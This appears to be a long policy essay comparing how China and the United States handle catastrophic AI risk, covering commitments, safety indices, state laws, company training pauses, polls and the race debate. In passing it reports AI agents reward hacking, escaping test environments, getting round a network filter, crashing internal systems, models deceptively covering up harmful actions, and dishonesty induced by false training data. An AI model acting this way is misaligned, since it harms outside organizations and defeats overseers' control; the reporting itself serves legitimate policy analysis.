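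Some of the research is about catastrophe. In a 2025 paper, researchers including Xu Wei of Tsinghua ran 14,400 simulations in which 12 language models made decisions in crises such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models chose harmful actions that nobody had asked for and then tried to cover them up. Models that reasoned better were often more dangerous and more deceptive. A team at Alibaba's research academy studied how a weak model could learn to supervise stronger ones by having two strong models debate each other. People would need a method like this to supervise an AI more capable than themselves.

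China has few independent organizations working on AI safety. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* argues that the main obstacle is a lack of money, rather than a lack of public concern about AI. A graduate who fears AI can make a well-paid career of safety work in San Francisco or London, but in China, outside a few research posts and poorly funded doctoral programmes, the same graduate has to do it as a hobby.

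China has few independent AI safety groups, although its 539 billionaires could easily fund more. The 2016 Charity Law places charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, and the government wants them to deliver services it approves of rather than set their own agendas. Most American safety groups depend on the kind of donor that this system discourages. The small number of Chinese groups is therefore better evidence of how China regulates charities than of how much people there worry about AI. The shortage still affects safety, because it leaves the government to lead the work.

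### What the companies have promised

The 17 companies that signed the *anquan* commitments in December 2024 promised to fund safety teams, test their models (partly by attacking them), protect data, secure their software and hardware, allow outside oversight and do research on frontier safety. CAICT asked them for details of their teams and tests within three months and referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies as examples. Concordia AI considered the commitments the Chinese industry's strongest joint position on safety, though nobody can penalize a company for breaking them.

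Five more companies had joined the commitments by July 2025, when CnAISDA presented a new version. In it, the companies promise to assess more carefully how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations, and to prevent risks in "frontier fields", without explaining what those risks are. They also dropped the earlier version's references to agents and robots. CAICT published summaries of 43 ways in which companies keep their promises, but Concordia AI found them too general to reveal much about any one company.

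That month Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a much more specific document, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It covers seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and AI research that nobody controls. For each danger it sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line beyond which the risk is intolerable. A developer whose model crosses a yellow line should add safeguards and restrict its use. If the model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its development or release.

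The researchers then tested 18 leading models, and none crossed a red line. In a later round they found that a model could become dishonest about unrelated subjects if as little as 1–5% of its training data was false.

This framework is voluntary and open to any developer. It had been available for nearly a year when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad) had not published their own safety frameworks.

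### How they compare with American companies

The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 letter asking for a pause, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Its staff collected public documents and test results up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts, including Zeng Yi, then graded the companies in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades. Scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

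| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind (US) | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F |
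| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F |

The ninth company, Mistral of France, came last with 0.33. The three Chinese companies averaged 0.74 and the five American ones 1.78. The index therefore supports the claim that Chinese companies do less about safety than the leading American companies, but not than all of them, because Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both scored higher than Elon Musk's xAI. Z.ai, DeepSeek, OpenAI and xAI all did worse than in the previous edition.

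"Existential safety" means having a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers failed all three Chinese companies on it, along with Meta and xAI, and thought the leading companies' efforts were inadequate too. The gap between American and Chinese companies is wide on testing and published policies, where Anthropic and OpenAI have done a good deal. It is narrower on preventing a loss of control over advanced AI, the danger that worries Amodei most.

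The Future of Life Institute could grade companies only on the information it could see, so a company that tests its models carefully but keeps the results private gets the same mark as one that doesn't test them. Four of the five American companies answered the questionnaire, but only one of the three Chinese companies did. The institute tried to reduce this bias by giving the reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. The reviewers concluded that the Chinese companies' marks mostly reflected their legal environment rather than their own initiative, and described leaving the matter to the government as "complete passivity".

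Visitors to the 2026 World AI Conference had a similar impression. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes Chinese frontier labs as generally treating safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority. That fits Sheehan's explanation of why they do so little voluntary testing. But if the rules are mostly about forbidden content, following them won't do much to prevent a catastrophe.

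### Looking for the test results

SemiAnalysis, a research firm based in California, searched the documents published with 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found model-specific safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. The developers had published only nine of these results by the day of release, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

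Its researchers accepted results on harmful answers, privacy, refusals, dangerous abilities and attempts to get round a model's safeguards, but not general statements that a company had tested its model, such as those in DeepSeek's public description of its training. They also didn't apply one model's result to the rest of its family. A company that released a model in ten sizes and published results only for the largest would therefore score 10%, even if its customers mostly used that one. The figure also includes 116 research models, according to the news site Arab48.

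SemiAnalysis gave no figure for American companies, which also release small models with little documentation, so the 3.6% figure can't show that Chinese companies are worse. It is more worrying that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model together with published tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Those tests matter most for catastrophe, and this finding doesn't depend on how anyone counts small models. SemiAnalysis cautions, though, that companies may have run such tests in private.

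Alex Colville, now at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviewed Chinese labs' technical papers and found accounts of agents that exploited network connections left open in their test environments, and sometimes crashed a company's internal systems. None of the papers described an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming an outsider, as OpenAI's agents did in July. That may be because it hasn't happened, or because nobody has disclosed it. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville notes that neither China nor the United States requires companies to tell the public about such incidents.

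Chinese developers understand *reward hacking*, which is what drove OpenAI's agents. It happens when an AI finds an unintended way to score well on a task instead of doing it properly. In June 2026 researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team wrote that reward hacking was "not a bug that can be patched", but a result of training a system hard towards an imperfect goal. These researchers are unlikely to believe that their own models will always do as they are told.

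CAICT also tested coding models in 2025 and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, Concordia AI reported. Companies can register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, but they don't have to take part.

Concordia AI runs its own monitoring platform, which tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for loss of control. In *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, it reported that all four risks had risen sharply within a year. In May 2026 it found that developers were getting better at preventing misuse, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it announced that its risk measures had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had just launched a new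 version of the platform, which makes the size of the increase harder to interpret. These trends cover companies from several countries, so they don't show that Chinese models are more dangerous than others. But Concordia AI probably wouldn't have published them if it only wanted to make Chinese AI look safe.

### GLM-5.3 and the open models

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model nearly as good at hacking as the best American ones, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It presented the model as a tool for defending computer systems.

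Z.ai normally lets anyone download its models, but it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Once weights are public, a company can't withdraw them, and users can strip out the safeguards. The delay gave software makers time to fix flaws before criminals could use the model to find them.

This is one of the few cases in which a Chinese developer changed a release because of what the model could do. Z.ai had built its reputation on open models, so the delay probably hurt it. A company also has commercial reasons to delay, since customers who can't download a model may pay for access to it. The episode is fairly good evidence that Z.ai takes cyberattacks seriously, but it is little evidence about whether the company fears losing control of its systems.

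Z.ai also published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, but later took it down. It now says future findings will appear in state databases. Chinese rules limit how companies may disclose such flaws, and Colville sees the change as a sign that a lab willing to be open still needs the government's permission.

Other signs of caution appeared that autumn. ByteDance set up a new safety department, and Moonshot restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks, as Concordia AI noted in October. How much such a department matters depends largely on whether its head can stop a release.

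Moonshot had been much less cautious in July, when it released Kimi K3 for anyone to download. Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular ranking for one kind of programming, becoming the first Chinese model to lead that ranking, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Xi praised open-source AI in Shanghai the day after the release. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials didn't consider the open release of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 or GLM-5.2 an unacceptable risk.

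Open releases are reasonable evidence for the priority claim. They bring Chinese companies users and goodwill around the world, and the companies and officials evidently thought these benefits were worth the danger. But the releases don't show that they see no danger, since a developer may think that the model can't yet do much harm, or that it will help defenders more than attackers. The first reason becomes weaker with each generation of models, and Z.ai's delay suggests that at least one company recognizes this.

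### What the public thinks

Polls regularly find Chinese people among the most optimistic in the world about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos polled people online, and its Chinese sample was more urban, educated and wealthy than the general population. The question was also about products and services, so most people would think of chatbots and phone apps rather than a system that nobody can shut down.

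Nick Corvino and Boshen Li surveyed about 1,000 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. About 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. The students ranked AI with the wrong goals as less of an extinction threat than nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or natural disasters. Yet about 85% thought the government should regulate AI, and about 60% thought that developing it safely would require cooperation between China and the United States.

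The extinction question somewhat supports the belief claim, at least for these students. The 80% figure doesn't, because a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still fear a catastrophe. For example, they might see a 95% chance that AI will make life much better and a 5% chance that it will kill everyone, and find that 5% chance intolerable.

Many AI researchers are optimistic about AI but still see a risk of catastrophe. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers around the world in late 2023, and about 68% thought that AI beyond human ability was more likely to turn out well than badly. Almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Similarly, a poll that finds Chinese citizens hopeful about AI doesn't show that they are indifferent to its risks.

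Students at two elite universities aren't typical of China either, and they answered before AI agents had broken into real companies. People in China may also hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes, which could inflate the share who say they are optimistic. But that wouldn't explain why so many students wanted the government to regulate AI, since Beijing was already doing so in early 2024 and both loyal and worried students would have given the same answer.

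## How seriously does the United States itself take catastrophic risk?

President Trump has called the danger a hoax, and a Chinese analyst could start with that remark to argue that Americans ignore AI risk. Eleven days before he made it, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) treated two documents he signed in June as a sign that Washington was starting to see AI safety as a strategic issue. Both readings have some support, because Trump's remarks are a poor guide to what his officials, the states and the companies have done.

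### From "safety" to "security", 2023 to 2025

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, defined a class of models that could seriously threaten national security. Such a model might help people with little expertise make biological or nuclear weapons, might enable powerful cyberattacks, or might evade "human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. Officials could not use the order to stop a release, but it was a binding text in which an American president acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI, nearly three years before Xi's first known mention of that risk.

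The reporting requirement for AI developers ended when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. That may have been a routine reversal of a predecessor's policy, so the policies Trump kept are better evidence of how his administration sees the risk.

The Trump administration kept the government's AI testing body but changed its name and purpose. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, wanted to lead an "inclusive, international network on the science of AI safety", according to Wasil and Durgin. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used regulation "under the guise of national security", and told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". His examples included cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but not loss of control.

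The centre went on testing models. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it examine early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Judging American policy by how often officials use the word "safety" would therefore exaggerate the change. The hazards they list are a better guide, as with *anquan*.

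The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July, was mainly a programme for building faster and removing "red tape". The plan also acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer. It proposed research on understanding and controlling AI systems, tests of frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, and a rule that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. It justified the control research on the grounds that armed forces can't rely on systems they can't predict. Such research could still help prevent a catastrophe, but the plan put no new safety duties on the companies that build frontier models.

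### The order and the memorandum of June 2026

Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May 2026 but cancelled the ceremony. He told reporters "We're leading China" and said he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to the Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the draft by Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who reportedly called it "just something doomers wanted". Trump signed what Lennett considers a nearly identical text twelve days later. The rivalry with China therefore served as a reason to delay a specific safety measure, though only by twelve days.

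The order he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works in three steps:

1. Security agencies develop a secret test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

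Companies can refuse, and under one clause the order can't be read as allowing a compulsory licence. Before the May draft, some officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", but the order gives no agency the power to withhold approval, which the FDA has over new medicines.

*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) contrasts the order with Trump's earlier policy. The shift looks smaller beside the Action Plan, which had already called for tests of frontier models. The order is good evidence that the administration takes AI-assisted hacking seriously, but little evidence about how it views other catastrophic risks, because only hacking ability makes a model "covered". A model that was poor at hacking would not be covered even if it could help design a pathogen or resisted being shut down.

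Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It also requires the systems they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines a system as controllable if people can monitor it and take corrective action. Agencies must also fund research on these properties and standardize their tests. The memorandum shows real concern about control, but its requirements cover the systems the government uses, not those companies train for themselves.

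Trump's memorandum replaced Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, in which Biden had told the AI Safety Institute to test whether models could act maliciously on their own or automate the development of other dangerous models. The public text of the new memorandum includes no such instruction, though Trump also ordered a classified annex.

Specialists disagree about how much changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a move from cautious governance to rapid adoption. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, thinks the memo was meant to provide both speed and safeguards. But Trump also wants the newest models available "without delay", and he doesn't explain what should happen when testing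 takes longer than commanders would like, a gap that TC260's Framework shares.

One provision of the memorandum could make AI systems harder to stop. It requires that no company be able to disable or substantially change a system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Soldiers have good reason to fear that a contractor might switch off their equipment during a war, but the provision also stops the people who know a model best from intervening on their own if it goes wrong. Nguyen explains that the provision followed a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its model in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance at home. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and a Chinese critic could fairly say that Washington punished it for its restraint.

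In the same memorandum, Trump accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". This accusation resembles the priority claim, and the public text offers no evidence for it. But he also tells the intelligence agencies to study foreign AI governance, so later American claims about China could be better informed.

### The accord of 29 September

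By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company that trains frontier models is supposed to set up four layers of control:

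- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Fifteen days after dismissing the danger as a hoax, Trump signed a text about keeping models under control. Signing committed him to little, because the accord created no legal duties, though he called it morally binding.

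The accord has other weaknesses. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't provide for a common auditor or a single testing method. The four layers also don't set a level of danger at which a company must stop training or withhold a model. Private auditors may also lack the knowledge to test for the worst misuse. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that only the federal government has both classified intelligence and the necessary weapons expertise.

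In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the force's members met the companies that signed the accord on 3 December and agreed on deadlines with them. By 31 December the companies should form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will introduce internal controls. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting.

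The deadlines let outsiders check whether the companies have done what they promised. But the auditors may start work a month before there are standards to audit against. The controls are meant to cover "critical areas", but nobody has yet fully defined those areas, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on reporting by the news site Semafor. A company could therefore meet every deadline without controlling the most dangerous behaviour.

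### What the states require

The binding American rules on catastrophic AI risk come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. No binding Chinese rule yet deals with catastrophe so directly.

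Under this law, the largest developers must publish a plan for managing such risks and then follow it. They write the plan themselves, so the law does more to make them consistent than to make them cautious. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground. Fines reach $1 million per violation, which is trivial compared with a training run that may cost billions.

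New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has also adopted a law on frontier AI. American legislators passed these laws despite warnings about China and opposition from the White House, which is good evidence that they believe the danger is real. A Chinese observer could answer that the federal government controls foreign policy and the armed forces but has no equivalent law, and that Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

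### Why a pause counts for more than a promise

American companies also stopped some of their own work in 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it had suspended some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. After its models broke into three real organizations during tests, Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

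OpenAI went further in September, saying it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got round a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. It would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

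A company that stops training loses time to competitors, and one that shelves a model gives up sales. Because of those losses, a pause is more credible evidence of concern about safety than a statement praising it.

There were also commercial reasons to stop. Businesses won't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. If it breaks into someone's computers, its maker could face lawsuits, and in the June order Trump told prosecutors to prioritize crimes committed with AI agents. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, and investors might have reacted badly to another public accident.

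These motives can make withholding a model much weaker evidence of worry. In the earlier example, withholding a profitable model raised the estimated probability that an actor was worried from 50% to 89%, because 40% of worried actors would withhold it but only 5% of unworried ones would. If commercial motives led 20% of unworried actors to withhold it, the estimate would rise only to 67%, not much above the 60% that followed from a statement alone.

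OpenAI's September pause is better evidence than the shelved release because it extended to training and testing that customers never see. Liability could still explain part of the pause, since an agent can also attack outsiders during training. Outsiders can't easily confirm that a company has stopped training, so they partly rely on the company's word. The independent evaluators Amodei proposed could check this if companies gave them enough access.

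The industry as a whole did not stop. American frontier labs launched or updated at least 10 to 12 models and variants in September, according to NDTV. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay appeared. These releases show that companies were willing to hold back particular work while still competing for customers. They don't prove that the pauses were fake, because companies may have finished training those models earlier, and the count treats a minor variant the same as a major new system. The August pauses lasted weeks, whereas Amodei hoped to gain a year or two.

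Written policies were a poor guide to what the companies did. In February, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, but it later suspended some of its training anyway.

### What Americans and AI researchers think

Americans are more cautious than their federal government. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt to strengthen American competitiveness, surveyed 3,128 adults in spring 2025. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Because the question combined safety with data security, some people may have been thinking mainly of privacy.

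In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 51% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew also surveyed 1,013 AI experts based in the United States, whom it found mostly through conference programmes, and only 15% of them felt the same way. But similar shares of both groups, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts, worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

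Fewer surveys include direct questions about catastrophe. In an online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults in May 2023, 61% agreed that AI could threaten civilization. Agreeing with such a statement in a poll is easy, and doesn't show that the issue affects how people vote. All of these surveys predate the incidents of 2026.

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, not all of them American, recruited through leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of those invited took part. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". When the question specified that people would be unable to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the difference shows how unsettled these estimates are. About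 70% thought AI safety research should have a higher priority.

Rendall and colleagues report that the same researchers put a 50% chance on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that estimates of the time until human-level AI have since become much shorter. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how urgent researchers now think the danger is.

### What has changed since 2024

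In a 2024 comparison of public statements, Wasil and Durgin found experts and policymakers in both the United States and China who acknowledged extreme risks. Representative Don Beyer argued that Congress couldn't ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction. Four senators, including Chuck Schumer, asked committees to assess how likely human-level AI was and how dangerous it would be. Another group of four, including the Republican Mitt Romney, warned that advanced AI could help people develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

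Wasil and Durgin also found two differences. Chinese texts combined AI safety with controls on political speech, and the United States had an AI safety institute that was building an international network, while China had announced no plans for such an institute. China has since gained CnAISDA, and the American institute has dropped "safety" from its name. The contrast between the two countries' leaders has also changed. Xi now warns about losing control of AI, and Trump has dismissed the danger. Someone using Wasil and Durgin's method today would not see that contrast, because they would find the fears of American company heads but miss Trump's dismissal.

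The belief claim, applied to the United States, fits Trump's public remarks but not the state legislators, the leading companies or many of his own officials. The priority claim fits the federal government well, since Trump opened the June order by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". An observer in Beijing would have about as much evidence that Washington puts growth and power first as Americans have that Beijing does.

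| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statements | Trump calls the danger a hoax but signed an accord on controlling models | Xi warns of losing control of AI but hasn't explained what he means |
| Binding rules | No federal law on catastrophic risk; California's law is in force and New York's starts in January 2027 | Mostly about political content and current harms; a mandatory safety standard for agents is in draft |
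| Standards | A secret federal test of hacking ability; the accord's minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027 | A detailed voluntary framework, updated yearly, that covers loss of control |
| Company practice | Anthropic and OpenAI publish more safety tests and paused some training; xAI scores below two Chinese companies | Few published tests for the worst dangers; Z.ai delayed releasing a model's weights |
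| Public opinion | 39% see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products; 80% want safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 83% see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products; about 85% of students surveyed at two elite universities want government regulation |

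## Would China keep going if the United States slowed down?

David Sacks predicted that China would "race ahead" during an American pause. For that to happen, Chinese companies would have to keep up their pace without new American models to learn from, and their government would have to let them. It would be more likely if Beijing were already trying to reach superintelligence first, as many people in Washington believe it is.

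### Is China racing?

"China does not appear to be racing towards AGI," Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025. Ó hÉigeartaigh studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and Loke is an independent researcher on Chinese AI. They reported that most of Beijing's influential advisers saw today's kind of AI as a promising step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), but probably not enough to get there. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The leaders wanted businesses to adopt AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued that the real race was between American companies, which used fear of Chinese AGI to justify it.

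Ó hÉigeartaigh put this more strongly in a 2026 book chapter, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, where he wrote that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer by one of his co-authors, traces the story through newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for instance, argued against AI safety regulation in an essay where he called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

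Only evidence from China can show whether the story is true, and some of that evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. In April 2026 Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers don't aim for AGI and want to use AI in manufacturing, health care, education and government. He added that the armed forces and security agencies want AI too. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) similarly finds that the two countries have different goals, and that state planning drives Chinese innovation while private investment drives American innovation.

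Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has even let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be surprising if the two countries were in a race.

Several Chinese companies, however, are openly trying to build AGI. DeepSeek and Moonshot say it is their goal. Alibaba's chief executive has called it his company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). The state helps such companies by increasing the supply of computing power and data, however officials intend to use the results. The companies are also capable. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a speaker on ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* said that everyone in the American AI community was "a little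 bit afraid", because America had seemed to be pulling further ahead in the previous months.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's article predates much of what Chinese officials have written about advanced AI. In September 2026, TC260 warned that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own progress. That warning could also lead a government to see self-improving AI as a prize.

For now, the best reading is that the Chinese government is not racing to superintelligence, but that some leading Chinese companies would like to reach it. Those who want an American Manhattan Project may therefore be trying to beat a rival project that doesn't exist. Rendall and colleagues fear that Beijing might start one if it hears often enough that it is in a race. But Sacks's prediction doesn't depend on a government plan, because Chinese companies could keep improving their models during an American pause as part of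 their ordinary business.

### How much Chinese companies gain by following

In December 2026 ChinaTalk published an analysis of how fast Chinese companies could catch up. It measures the American lead as the number of months a Chinese company takes to match an American model. Its figure for the lead comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models' progress. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average.

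ChinaTalk then uses an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, to work out how large the American lead ought to be. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how AI has improved with more computing power in the past, that advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months.

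The actual lead is only about half that long. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which it estimates lets Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of the 13 months.

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs benefit from staying close behind American ones, like a cyclist who rides in another's slipstream and spends less energy for the same speed. They can adopt efficiency gains that American labs have already proved, and by waiting a few months they can buy the same specialized training data for far less than the first buyers paid. Other ideas reach them through blog posts, gossip or spies. ChinaTalk estimates that if they had nobody to follow, they would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

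The numbers are less reliable than they look, even though 13 minus 6.5 is close to the seven months that Epoch AI found. ChinaTalk says that evidence on distillation is scarce, and IFP had to rely on evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its own R1 model. Other researchers have reached broadly similar figures, but their estimates vary widely.

The seven-month figure may also understate the American lead. Epoch AI dates each model by its public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese labs seem to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the lead. Speakers in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* also thought that American companies probably had stronger systems they hadn't released. If the true lead is nine months and computing power alone would explain a lead of 13, distillation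 has closed only four months of that gap. Either Chinese companies gain less by following than IFP thinks, or America's computing advantage is worth more than 13 months.

Epoch AI gives a lower figure for the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download. That figure covers open models from every country, including those from the US company Meta, so it doesn't measure how far China is behind.

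Chinese companies seem to have used distillation most for coding. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's February disclosure about distillation covered roughly 16 million exchanges between Chinese companies and its models. About 13 million came from MiniMax, which concentrated on AI agents that write software. A campaign by Alibaba, disclosed in September, involved 151 million exchanges and also targeted software engineering. Safety researchers also worry most about fast progress in coding, because an agent that writes good software can help hackers and help build its own successor.

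### What an American slowdown would cost

The effect of a slowdown depends on what American companies stop doing. They could keep building models at full speed but test each one longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because the models still improve as fast inside the labs. It argues that such delays might preserve or even widen the American lead, since Chinese companies would have to wait for new models to learn from.

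As a simplified example, suppose a Chinese company can match an American model either 6.5 months after its release, by learning from its outputs, or 13 months after the Americans finish it, by working alone. The company uses whichever method gets it there sooner, and nobody steals or leaks the model before release.

| Extra testing before release | Real lead: from completion to the Chinese match | Public lead: from release to the Chinese match |
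|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 6 months | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1 month |

With six months of extra testing, customers see the same gap as before, while the American company's real lead nearly doubles. This holds only until the delay reaches 6.5 months. After that, the Chinese company does better working alone, and each further month of testing shortens the public lead by a month. With a delay of more than 13 months, the Chinese model would come out first.

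A long, real lead also helps the country less if only the lab can use the model. The armed forces and the people who defend power grids and hospitals against hackers would need early access to it. And longer testing does little about accidents that happen during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July.

American companies could instead limit the computing power they use to develop new models. Their models would then improve more slowly, but ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose only part of its lead. Each step up in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of the computing power it uses for development falls back only a little.

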